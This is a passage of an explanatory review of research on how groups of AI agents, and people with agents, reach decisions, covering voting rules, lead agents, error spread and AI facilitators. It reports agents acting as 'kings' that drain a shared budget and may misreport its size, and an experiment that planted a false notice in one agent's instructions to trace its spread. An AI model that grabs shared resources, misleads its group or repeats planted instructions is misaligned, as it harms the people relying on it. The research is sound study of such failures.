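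Since 1985, psychologists have studied how groups decide when information is split among their members, using tasks called hidden profiles. Every member receives some shared facts that favour a wrong option, plus a fact that nobody else has. Only the combined facts reveal the right option. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks for AI agents. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate people. The shared facts make two towns look attractive, one beyond a bridge and the other beyond a tunnel. They also include a mudslide on the walking trails to a hill. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Two more facts, also held by different agents, together show that a burning truck blocks the tunnel.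 The right choice is the hill, which people can still reach by road.

Across 15 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, agents chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7 per cent of the time. Before discussion, between 8 and 22 per cent of the agents were right, depending on the model, so a majority vote without discussion would usually have failed. These models date from 2025 or earlier but are much newer than Llama 3. The problem does not shrink steadily as models improve. The best group, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67 per cent, while groups built on versions of GPT-5 did little better than some built on older, smaller models.

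People have the same difficulty. On three of the tasks, discussion raised the accuracy of human groups from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent, compared with 60.4 per cent for people who had all the facts from the start. Discussion raised the accuracy of agents built on GPT-4.1 from 0.8 to 23.3 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent for agents that had all the facts from the start.

To find out whether the agents failed to share their facts or failed to combine them, Li and colleagues made every agent share all its facts in the first round. On 18 of the tasks, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 4 to 93 per cent and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 17 to 98 per cent, so the agents could combine the facts well once they had them.

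Milder measures had mixed results. GPT-4.1 groups did better with 15 rounds of discussion than with 5 or 20. Asking them to share all their information raised accuracy only to 47 per cent. Instructing one agent to dissent raised the accuracy of a GPT-4.1 group from 23 to 49 per cent, but cut that of a Gemini 2.5 Flash group from 89 to 31 per cent. A company that wants a dissenting agent should therefore test the idea with the model it uses.

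A short discussion procedure raised accuracy on the same 18 tasks to between 73 and 80 per cent for three models that had scored below 18 per cent without it. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes.

An earlier section suggested giving the committee's agents different documents to make their mistakes less alike. Given the hidden-profile results, that advice holds only if the agents share what they find. The agent with the accounts might know that a large loan falls due in March, and the agent with the delivery record might know that the supplier buys its parts on credit. Neither fact is necessarily alarming on its own. The company can't rely on the agents to ask each other for such facts, so it should require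 each agent to list what it has found before anyone recommends a decision.

### When the agents want different things

The agents in these tests shared a goal, which helps explain why they agreed so easily. *RoundTable* (Cho, Shu and colleagues, 2024) tested agents with competing goals. Three agents built on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, had to divide three kinds of goods. Each agent valued a different good most and tried to maximise its own benefit. In each of ten rounds, they exchanged messages, proposed divisions and voted. If no proposal won, the previous division stood.

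Under unanimity, the group achieved 34 per cent of the greatest possible total benefit after three rounds and 48 per cent after ten. The five other rules, including majority voting, reached between 77 and 80 per cent by the end. The result stayed unchanged in 93 per cent of rounds under unanimity. But unanimity produced the most equal outcomes, with the worst-off agent getting 88 per cent as much as the best-off, compared with 64 per cent under majority voting. Buchanan and Tullock's theory predicts both effects. A company that tells one agent to cut costs and another to avoid risk should therefore not expect the quick agreement that Kaesberg and colleagues saw.

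More discussion did not solve the problem, and in most cases performance peaked in the middle rounds. Over time the messages became 84 per cent longer, and their similarity to the previous round's messages rose to 90 per cent. When Cho and colleagues used such signs in the language to decide when to stop, they halved the number of rounds and improved the results by 13 per cent. The contract committee could likewise close the discussion after the first round that brings no new fact or objection, provided that every agent has already listed the facts that only it holds.

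## Does a group of AI agents work better with a leader?

The groups in the previous section had no member who divided the work or decided the final answer. Many AI systems give both jobs to a lead agent. It splits a task into parts, assigns each part to another agent, checks the results, and either combines them or sends a part back for more work. On the contract committee, a lead agent might divide a supplier's documents among the other agents. If the agent reading the accounts missed a loan, the lead agent could ask it to look again before writing the recommendation.

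Developers set how much authority the lead agent has. They decide whether it adopts its workers' majority answer or writes its own, whether it can overrule them, and when it stops asking for more answers. If it can overrule its workers, the decision rule is leader-led, but if it must adopt their majority answer, it only organises a vote.

### The same tasks under five arrangements

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares five ways of arranging AI agents, two of which have a lead agent. The expanded version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. In the first arrangement, a single agent did each task from start to finish. Three agents worked separately in the second, debated as peers for three rounds in the third, and worked under a lead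 agent for up to five rounds in the fourth. The fifth had a lead agent and also let the workers message each other. All five had the same tools and task instructions, and about the same amount of computing for reasoning.

The table gives the single agent's success rate on five of the task sets and the relative change when a group did the work.

| Task | Single agent | Agents working apart | Peers who debate | Lead agent |
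|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Sequential planning | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

On financial analysis, a lead agent raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. On sequential planning, every kind of group did worse than a single agent, including groups with a lead agent whose workers exchanged messages (−39.1 per cent). On tasks that agents carry out by typing commands to a computer, a lead agent reduced the success rate from 34.4 to 27.8 per cent. The results for these tasks and for fixing software are less certain, because each combination covered only 20 tasks. Across all six sets of tasks, groups did about as well as single agents on average (−0.3 per cent).

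The difference between financial analysis and planning comes from how well the work divides. To assess a merger, one worker could read the regulatory news, another could read the company's filings and a third could study the likely effect on operations. The lead agent could then combine their findings. The planning tasks came from the game Minecraft, where a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. Under a lead agent, one worker researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and only the third did necessary work. The messages between them took computing that a single agent could have used for the task.

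Checking a supplier resembles the financial tasks, because different agents can read the accounts and the delivery record at the same time. Negotiating with the supplier is closer to the planning tasks, because each offer depends on the reply to the last one. A company could therefore use a lead agent with several worker agents for the checks and a single agent for the negotiation.

### Is one agent already good enough?

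Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents reduce performance when a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. The agents still need to coordinate as much, but they have fewer failures to correct. The researchers later added two task sets, on which this threshold matched the results for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set.

They call this their most robust finding, but the statistical evidence for it is mixed. The effect is no longer statistically significant once they allow for similarities among results from the same task set (p = 0.105, where the usual limit is 0.05). Success rates are still significantly higher on tasks where single agents do well, as expected. There are also exceptions on both sides of the threshold. Peers did better than a single agent that already succeeded on 62.9 per cent of office tasks, and a group with a lead agent did worse than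 a single agent that succeeded on only 34.4 per cent of command-line tasks.

The threshold also doesn't apply directly to a vote on whether to approve a contract. An agent guessing between two options is right half the time, but guessing would almost never fix a piece of software. A committee agent that is right 70 per cent of the time may therefore still benefit from working with other agents.

The full statistical model predicts success from the AI model's ability, the task and several measures of coordination. It explains about 37 per cent of the variation in results it was not fitted to (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A simpler model with only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measures of coordination add little. The full model identified the best arrangement for 87 per cent of held-out combinations from the same task sets.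 When Kim and colleagues tried it on three newer AI models, it always predicted that a lead agent whose workers also exchanged messages would do best, but this arrangement was never the best. The study is therefore better evidence about which kinds of task suit a group than about how well a particular group will do, so a company should test both a single agent and a group on its own past contracts.

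### Do errors multiply without a leader?

The study reports "error amplification" factors of 17.2 for agents working apart, 7.8 for peers and 4.4 for groups with a lead agent. These factors come from the logs of the agents' work and estimate how much extra computing resulted from failures of coordination. They don't mean that agents working apart gave 17 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible because single agents failed on about 53 per cent of tasks.

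Kim and colleagues also define a task-level factor, the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates give slightly lower figures of 1.18 for agents working apart and 1.01 for groups with a lead agent. Single agents succeeded on 46.6 per cent of tasks, agents working apart on 37.0 per cent and groups with a lead agent on 46.3 per cent.

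Even this smaller difference does not show that a lead agent is better than a vote, because none of the five arrangements used a majority vote on separate answers, which did well in earlier sections. When the three agents worked apart, the system joined their outputs without comparing them, so nothing could correct a mistake. The comparison shows that some form of checking helps, and peers who debated did about as well overall as groups with a lead agent.

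Lead agents reduced some kinds of mistake. Agents failed to use something they had already established in 8.3 per cent of cases under a lead agent, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 per cent for single agents. Groups also made mistakes that a single agent can't make, such as misreading one another's messages or disagreeing about who should do what. These mistakes occurred in 1.8 per cent of cases under a lead agent, 3.2 per cent among peers, and 12.4 per cent when workers communicated with both a lead agent and one another.

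### What coordination costs

A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns per task, where a turn is one exchange of reasoning and response. Agents working separately took 11.4, agents debating as peers 26.1, groups with a lead agent 27.7, and groups with both a lead agent and peer debate 44.3. Replacing debate with a lead agent saved no turns. Groups with a lead agent also achieved about a third as many successes per token as single agents (tokens are the fragments of words in which models read and write). Since their success rates were similar, the groups used about three times as many tokens, so the messages between agents seem to have been additional to the matched reasoning budget.

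The number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to their average turn counts. It predicts about 69 turns with six agents and 157 with ten. In separate tests with up to nine agents, groups built on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while a lead agent using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from more than five.

More turns don't always mean a longer wait, because workers can act at the same time. If three documents take ten minutes each to read, one agent needs thirty minutes to read them all, while three agents reading one each need ten. The lead agent can then spend up to twenty minutes assigning and checking work before the group becomes slower than one agent.

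### When the leader is wrong

A lead agent can catch its workers' mistakes, but its own mistakes spread to the whole group. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions, then counted how many agents repeated it or relied on it. In CrewAI and LangGraph, two widely used systems with a lead agent, every agent adopted the error when it started with the lead agent. When it started with a worker, only 15.9 per cent of agents in CrewAI and 9.7 per cent in LangGraph did.

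Groups without a leader were not safe either. In further tests, the error eventually reached 98 per cent of agents in groups of peers and 92 per cent in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next. Xie and colleagues model the spread much like that of an infection. If β is the probability that one agent passes the error to another in a round, and *k* of an agent's contacts already hold it, the agent adopts the error in that round with probability

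1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

The estimated chance that a mistaken agent passes its error to another in one round (β) was 67 per cent in groups with a lead agent and 37 per cent among peers. A worker who hears only from a mistaken lead agent therefore has a 96 per cent chance of adopting the error within three rounds. An agent with three mistaken peers has a 75 per cent chance of adopting it in a single round. Once an agent had adopted the error, its estimated chance of abandoning it was at most 2.5 per cent per round.

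Ordinary mistakes probably spread less easily than these, because the notice was part of an agent's instructions, which models are trained to follow. But a reviewer in the group did not reliably stop the error. Xie and colleagues had more success with separate software that splits each message into claims, compares them with facts it has already confirmed, and blocks any that conflict. This kept the error out of the final result in at least 89 per cent of runs. To reduce the amount of checking, the software can be set to verify uncertain claims only if they come from central agents.

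The contract committee could use the same approach. If the lead agent tells its workers that a parent company guarantees the supplier's debts, someone should find the guarantee before the workers rely on that claim. A human can also do this check or make the final decision.

### Leader or peers on the same questions

Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, compared groups that had a leader with groups of peers. Groups of seven agents judged 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false. In some groups, six workers reported to a lead agent, which decided after one round. In others, peers exchanged judgements until they all agreed, for up to ten rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements under the weighting that most often worked best.

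| Arrangement | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 64 | 70 | 67 | 1 |
| Lead agent with six workers | 80 | 82 | 80 | 1 |
| Three-level hierarchy | 75 | 78 | 79 | 1 |
| Peers who each hear from two others | 75 | 79 | 78 | 5.1 to 5.8 |
| Peers who all hear from one another | 78 | 85 | 83 | 3.2 to 3.8 |

The group with a lead agent was much faster than the groups of peers and about as accurate. Fully connected peers were slightly more accurate with two of the three models, but the gaps of two or three points may be due to chance. The workers' accuracy changed with the weight the lead agent gave their reports, although information was supposed to flow only from the workers to the lead agent.

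Peer agents used 6,100 to 7,700 tokens per claim when they all heard from one another, and 7,200 to 8,200 when each had two contacts. Groups with more contact used fewer tokens because they agreed sooner, but more contact also led to more wrong answers that the agents held with high confidence. A group with a lead agent should use fewer tokens than either, since each of the seven agents answers only once.

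The lead agent in this experiment read the six workers' reports and formed its own view, and a formula then combined all seven judgements. The formula gives the leader's view a weight of *a* and each worker's view a weight of 1 − *a*, and scales each weight in proportion to the agent's stated confidence. The best results usually came with *a* = 0.75. If all seven agents are equally confident, the leader then has three votes and each worker has one, so the leader prevails if at least two of the six workers agree with it.

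Groups of GPT-4o agents were right on 77 per cent of the claims when each agent had one vote, 82 per cent when the leader had three votes, and 77 per cent when only the leader's view counted. Giving the leader extra weight makes sense because it reads the workers' reports before it judges. On the contract committee, a lead agent could have more weight than each of the other agents without being able to overrule all of them.

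### Should the strongest agent lead?

Han and colleagues also mixed models in the three-level hierarchy. When GPT-4o led, with the weaker GPT-3.5 in half of the group below it, the final decision was right on 82 per cent of the claims. When GPT-3.5 led, with GPT-4o in half of the group, the decision was right on 77 per cent, so the stronger workers did not fully make up for the weaker leader.

The weak leader also agreed more often with the weaker half of its group. It agreed with workers that ran on its own model 81 per cent of the time and with the stronger GPT-4o workers 69 per cent of the time. Han and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards familiar reasoning. A simpler explanation may be that agents on the same model often agree even without reading one another's reports.

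Kim and colleagues found the opposite in web browsing, where a weak lead agent with strong workers did slightly better than a strong lead agent with weak workers in all three companies' model families. For Anthropic's models, the success rate was 42 per cent with the weak leader and 37 per cent with the strong one. The two results are compatible if the best model should do the hardest part of the work. In web browsing, the workers have to find the information, while in the fact-checking task the leader has to judge claims that everyone can already see. The contract committee would therefore need a strong worker if the hard part was searching company records, and a strong leader if it was choosing between price and risk.

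### Leaders who share a budget

The lead agents described so far had no interests of their own. A leader might behave differently if it competed with the other agents for a shared resource, such as a purchasing budget. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced a simulation in which AI agents harvest a shared resource that regrows if they leave enough of it. Most of the models exhausted the resource, and even the best model sustained it in fewer than 54 per cent of runs.

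*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to this simulation. In each cycle, candidates propose a policy, the other agents vote, and the candidate with the most votes wins. All agents then decide privately how much to take. The leader can't force anyone to obey, but it sees what each agent took, reports on the harvest and opens the discussion. Candidates range from altruistic to competitive, and those that aim to maximise the group's reward win most often.

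Elected leadership raised the group's total harvest by 55.4 per cent and made the resource last 128.6 per cent longer. Groups with an elected leader also did better than those with a fixed one. Part of the benefit may come from voters being able to avoid a competitive leader, which a group with a fixed leader cannot do. An elected leader also gives the group a plan to follow, which may help even if nobody has authority over anyone else.

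Leaders with more power over the resource itself had the opposite effect. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. After each round, the money left in the pool doubled, up to a maximum of $120, but the pool collapsed if less than $12 remained. Each $3 an agent took earned it one point but reduced every agent's share of the remaining pool, including its own, by 0.75 points. The agent therefore gained 0.25 points immediately, while the other three lost a total of 2.25.

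In one version, all four agents were equal and could take up to $30 each. In another, a "boss" had the same limit but chose last, after seeing what the others had taken. In a third, a "king" also chose last and could take everything that was left. In a fourth, the king also told the others how much was in the pool, and could lie. For six of the models, the pool lasted all 12 rounds in the following shares of runs:

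| Arrangement | Runs in which the pool lasted |
|---|---|
| Four equal agents | 90% |
| Boss who chooses last | 47% |
| King who can take everything | 23% |
| King who also reports the size of the pool | 13% |

These averages come from only five runs per model and hide large differences. Both GPT-4o and GPT-5 kept the pool going in every run under a boss, but under an honest king GPT-4o did so in every run and GPT-5 in none. A company can't assume a model that leads responsibly under one set of rules will do so under another.

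Faulkner and colleagues let their leaders propose a plan and let the group replace them, while Borah gave leaders an advantage in taking the resource and held no elections. If the committee's agents buy from a common budget, the lead agent should therefore be able to assign reviews and propose how to divide the money, but should have no higher spending limit than the others. The results with the boss suggest that an equal limit is not enough, so the lead agent should also have to state its own claim on the budget before seeing the others' claims.

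## What happens when people and AI agents decide together?

The agents in the last two sections worked only with other agents. When people and agents decide together, people may copy an agent's view, resist it, or stop reading the documents because an agent has read them. Most experiments on this involve one person and one AI system, as when a manager consults an agent before signing a contract. Fewer experiments add AI to a group of people, and those that do usually give it no vote.

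### Are people and AI better together?

When a manager decides better with an AI agent's help than without it, researchers call this human augmentation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reserves the term "synergy" for cases in which the two together also do better than the AI alone. A company can have augmentation without synergy, in which case it would get better decisions by leaving the manager out.

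The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, most of which used older AI that did not generate text. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better.

A new analysis by the same team, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Few of these studies were in the 2024 analysis, but the pattern is the same. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of people without it. In the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever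 did better alone, the people or the AI (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

The two analyses cover different experiments, so the larger shortfall doesn't mean that collaboration has got worse since 2024. The comparison is also slightly too strict, because luck partly determines whether the person or the AI scores higher in an experiment. If the person and the AI were equally good and a study tested each of them 50 times, this would create a shortfall of about 0.08 even for a combination that was just as good, which is too little to explain 0.35. A bigger reason for caution is that AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular use.

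### When does a second judgement help?

Suppose a manager is right about 70 per cent of contracts and an agent about 80 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 56 per cent of contracts and both are wrong on 6 per cent. They disagree on the other 38 per cent, with the agent right on 24 per cent and the manager on 14 per cent. If the manager has the final say but settles disagreements no better than a coin toss would, she will be right on 56 + 19 = 75 per cent of contracts. She does better than she would alone but worse than the agent would alone, as in the two meta-analyses.

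To beat the agent, she would have to choose the right side in more than 63 per cent of their disagreements (24 out of 38). She can do that only if she can tell when the agent is likely to be wrong, for example because she has dealt with the supplier before. If her mistakes overlapped with the agent's as much as Kohli found between AI models, that figure would rise to 71 per cent, because the agent would be wrong in a smaller share of their disagreements.

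People can learn when to trust an agent if they find out how earlier decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the experiments from the 2024 meta-analysis. When people received both explanations from the AI and feedback on results, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone. When people received explanations without feedback, the two together tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. The experiments differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. A company could still apply it cheaply by showing managers what the agents recommended on past contracts and how those contracts turned out.

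The manager's and the agent's relative abilities also matter. In the 2024 meta-analysis, collaboration helped more when people were better than the AI, and human involvement often reduced performance when the AI was better. In the 2026 analysis, people improved most over their unaided performance when the AI was stronger than they were. These findings are compatible because a strong agent can greatly improve a weak manager's decisions even though she will still sometimes overrule it when it is right.

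Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results, on both comparisons, when people and AI divided the work. Suppose a manager judges a supplier's reliability correctly 90 per cent of the time but its finances only 60 per cent, and an agent's figures are the reverse. If their judgements on the two questions are independent, either of them alone gets both right 54 per cent of the time. If each judges only the question they are better at, they get both right 81 per cent of the time. The researchers did not assign the division of labour at random across studies, so something else about those tasks may explain part of the advantage.

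### An AI facilitator without a vote

On a committee, an agent can also help by running the discussion. Groups of people, like groups of agents, often fail at hidden-profile tasks, in which members must combine facts that only some of them hold. Two large experiments on whether an AI facilitator helps led to different conclusions.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,475 people and formed 281 groups of five decision-makers. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw a single message asking them to share what they knew, some had an untrained human facilitator, and some had a facilitator built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Neither kind of facilitator had any facts about the cities.

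Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 available facts than groups without help. Every member contributed a new fact in 61 per cent of the groups with the AI facilitator, compared with 39 per cent of those without help. The AI often addressed quiet members by name, and did so more than human facilitators. The best city was chosen by 23 per cent of groups with the AI facilitator, 31 per cent of those without help and 30 per cent of those with a human facilitator, but these differences were not statistically significant.

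In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 414 people in 138 groups of three chose among three candidates for a university post. After each new message, OpenAI's GPT-5 rated how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue against an emerging agreement. It sent a message only if one of these scored above 70 out of 100. These messages went to the whole group in one version and privately to each member in another. In each version, 26 of 46 groups (56.5 per cent) reached the right decision, compared with 15 of 46 (32.6 per cent) without a facilitator.

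| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Members' information at the start | Favoured the same wrong city for everyone | Favoured a different candidate for each member |
| How to weigh the facts | Members judged for themselves | The candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings was best |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| When the facilitator wrote | Every 90 seconds, and when addressed | When it rated a message as useful enough |
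| What counted as correct | A majority reported the right city | All three members chose the right candidate |
| Correct without a facilitator | 31% | 33% |
| Correct with an AI facilitator | 23% | 57% |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain why the results differ so much. A rough 95 per cent interval for the effect in the city task, estimated from the numbers of groups, runs from 23 points worse to 6 points better, which excludes a gain of 24 points. But no experiment has varied the model, the task and the timing separately, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from GPT-5.

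Differences between the tasks may explain much of the difference in results. In Córdova's groups, which had three members and three candidates, one member started with information that favoured the right candidate, but nobody in Alsobay's groups did. Córdova's groups also knew exactly how to compare the candidates once they had the facts, whereas Alsobay's groups had to decide how much each fact mattered.

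Alsobay's groups seem to have made poor use of the facts they mentioned. If they had scored each city by subtracting the bad points they mentioned from the good ones, 63 per cent of the groups with an AI facilitator and 60 per cent of those without help would have chosen the best city. At least 40 per cent of the groups with a facilitator and 29 per cent of those without one had therefore mentioned enough facts to identify the best city but chose another. The groups' choices were also much more closely related to what they said about the city they had favoured at the start than to what they said about the best one. In Li and colleagues' tests, groups of AI agents nearly always found the right answer once every agent had shared its facts. The contract committee could therefore agree in advance how to weigh price, delivery and security, and have an agent enter each fact in a table that the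 managers check.

The two studies also used different decision rules. Córdova and colleagues paid a bonus only if all three members chose the right candidate, so a group with two correct votes counted as wrong. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading a last dissenter, and the gain might have been smaller under a majority vote. In Alsobay's experiment, counting only unanimous correct votes as right would have changed little, because 254 of the 281 groups were unanimous.

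A facilitator that writes to the whole group seems preferable to one that messages members privately. Groups were equally accurate with either, but participants rated the shared facilitator significantly better on seven of eight questions, and some disliked not knowing what the private one had told the others. The facilitators in both experiments had no facts of their own and no stake in the outcome. An agent that votes on a contract and also summarises the debate could leave out points against its own view, so the committee should give the two jobs to different agents.

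### Who adapts to whom?

An agent can influence a group even as an ordinary member. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of 24 develop a shared description of an abstract shape. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired members at random. Both members of a pair wrote a sentence about the shape, then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. People earned more money for higher scores. They knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not which ones or how many.

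All the agents ran on the same mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The table shows the average similarity of the members' final descriptions, where 1 means identical.

| AI agents | People | Similarity at the end | Who moved more towards the other side's first descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 | |
| 3 | 21 | 0.75 | Agents, but not significantly |
| 8 | 16 | 0.53 | People |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 | People |
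| 18 | 6 | 0.73 | People |

The groups with 3 and 18 agents agreed about equally well, but on different kinds of description. With 3 agents, the common words included "rabbit" and "sit". With 18, they included "triangle" and "asymmetrical", and the people in the group were less happy with the final description. The agents had an advantage because their first descriptions were already much alike and they changed their descriptions less than people did in the early rounds.

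The study had 127 human participants across all conditions, but their numbers match a single group of 24 per condition. Members of a group influenced one another, so a statistical test that treats them as separate cases can't distinguish the effect of 8 agents from the peculiarities of one group. The dip in the middle of the table could disappear with more groups. It also depends on the model, since a group with 8 agents built on a smaller one reached 0.73 instead of 0.53. When the researchers told the 8 agents to keep to their own wording, agreement fell by a further 9.6 per cent, but the agents had more influence on the ideas in the final description.

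After the game, each person looked at nine of their exchanges, guessed whether the partner was human or AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. On a five-point scale, willingness was 0.46 points lower when they thought the partner was an AI, after allowing for how similar the descriptions were. In the group with 18 agents, people were more willing to adopt descriptions from partners they thought were AI, but that group had only six people. The ratings also don't prove that people resisted a description because they thought an AI had written it, since they may have guessed "AI" when they disliked the description.

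The game had no right answer and no vote, and it paid people to say the same thing as their partner, so these results don't show that a mixed committee would choose worse suppliers. The game is more like a committee agreeing on what it means by a "reliable supplier". Three agents built on one model might start with nearly the same definition, and the managers might adopt it without anyone arguing for it. Managers can guard against this by writing down their own criteria before they read the agents'.

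In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), 240 people and 240 agents chose between roads over 40 rounds. They were split into groups of 20, of which eight had 5 agents, eight had 10 and eight had 15. Agents and people reacted to the same warning in opposite ways, so a company can't assume that adding agents to a committee has the same effect as adding people. The researchers filled the places in groups with more people before the others, so the groups may also have differed in who joined them.

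### A board made up of AI agents

Researchers at INSEAD, a business school in France, and at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania compared whole boards. Six boards of human executives and one board of AI agents discussed the same business case with the same agenda. Stern (2026), in *Aye, robot*, reports that the human boards met for two hours and then assessed themselves. Independent human experts and AI assessors also rated all seven boards on eight criteria:

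- decision quality
- whether the company could carry out the decision
- collective learning
- participation by directors
- use of facts
- a fair and inclusive process
- depth of exploration
- the chair's performance

Both sets of assessors rated the AI board higher on almost everything. They found that the human boards made little use of the papers sent out before the meeting and kept returning to the same options without settling on a clear strategy. The AI board quoted figures from the documents, resolved discrepancies between them and set out next steps. It did worse on the informal and cultural side of governance, and INSEAD's summary of *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* lists trust-building and empathy as weaknesses. Neither account gives the scores or the number of assessors, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

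The experiment had only one AI board, so it can't show how much such boards vary. A second run of the same agents, or a board built on another model, might have reached a different decision. The ratings also don't show whether the AI board's decision would have made the company more money, because no company carried it out and the case had no known correct answer. A clear plan with targets and next steps looks good in a transcript even if the strategy is wrong, and hesitation may be sensible when the facts are uncertain. The AI assessors may also have preferred arguments that resembled their own.

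The experiment compared human boards with an AI board, so it did not directly test a mixed one. Its most useful result for the contract committee may be that the human directors made little use of their papers. An agent could summarise the documents and list discrepancies before the meeting, which would give the managers some of the AI board's advantage without giving the agent a vote. Stanislav Shekshnia, who led the research at INSEAD, made a similar suggestion to Stern. He also proposed using AI to work out alternatives when management presents only one option, and to coach the discussion.

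### When AI agents have a vote

A few organisations are said to have given an AI system a vote. According to *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026), the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures appointed a system called Vital in 2014 and gave it a vote on investments. In 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, appointed an AI system to its board as a voting member. Other companies have not gone as far. International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi, for example, made its system an observer without a vote. These cases don't show whether an AI's vote improves decisions, because nobody has compared the boards' decisions with what they would have decided without it.

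No published experiment appears to have given AI agents votes in mixed groups and compared a leader-led rule, a majority vote and unanimity on the same decisions. The closest studies vary who is in the group but not the decision rule. For example, *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) uses groups of people, groups of AI agents and mixed groups. Each member picks one statement as most representative of the group, but no rule combines these choices into a decision.

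A company could fill part of this gap with its own records. If every member of the contract committee votes privately on each contract, the company can work out what each rule would have decided from the same five votes. If the committee also voted on past contracts whose results are known, but which neither the managers nor the agents have seen, the company could check which rule was right most often.

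This method can't capture how a rule changes the members' behaviour. Managers may read a contract more carefully if each of them has a veto, and they may leave the work to the agents if three agents can outvote them. To measure such effects, the company would have to assign each contract at random to one of the three rules and have the committee decide it under that rule. If one rule led to the right decision 84 per cent of the time and another 78 per cent, the company would need about 670 contracts under each rule to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Few purchasing committees handle that many, so researchers would probably have to run the experiment across many committees.

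## Which decisions should an AI agent be allowed to take alone?

A committee of five is too slow and expensive for small purchases such as printer paper. For these, the company can let an agent decide alone, have a person and an agent decide one after the other, or combine their votes. *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh, 2019) compares these three structures and examines five ways in which human and AI decisions differ: how precisely the company must define the problem, how easily people can understand the decision, how many alternatives there are, how fast the decision is, and whether the same facts always lead to the same result.

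Full delegation makes sense when the company can state exactly what it wants, there are many options, speed and consistency matter, and nobody will ask for detailed reasons. Restocking standard screws from 300 approved suppliers is an example. If part of the goal is hard to put into words, the agent can cut the 300 suppliers to five and leave the choice to a manager. The manager can also go first, naming three suppliers she trusts and letting the agent pick the cheapest on the day. Combining the votes of a person and an agent takes more resources than having them decide in sequence, but it can be worthwhile even when neither is the better predictor, according to *Better Together*, a research summary from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

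People may take less care once they know that someone else will decide, and these factors leave that out. Economists studied this problem between superiors and subordinates long before companies had AI agents.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior and a subordinate who choose among projects whose value neither knows at first. Suppose that a manager and a human buyer must choose a supplier. The manager's favourite would earn the company *B*. The buyer's favourite would give him a private benefit *b*, for example because it means less work, and would earn the company α*B* on average. If the manager's favourite is chosen, the buyer gets β*b* on average. α and β lie between 0 and 1 and are high when the two want similar things. The manager finds out what every supplier is worth with probability *E*, and the buyer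 does so with probability *e*. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, but the extra effort is a burden to them.

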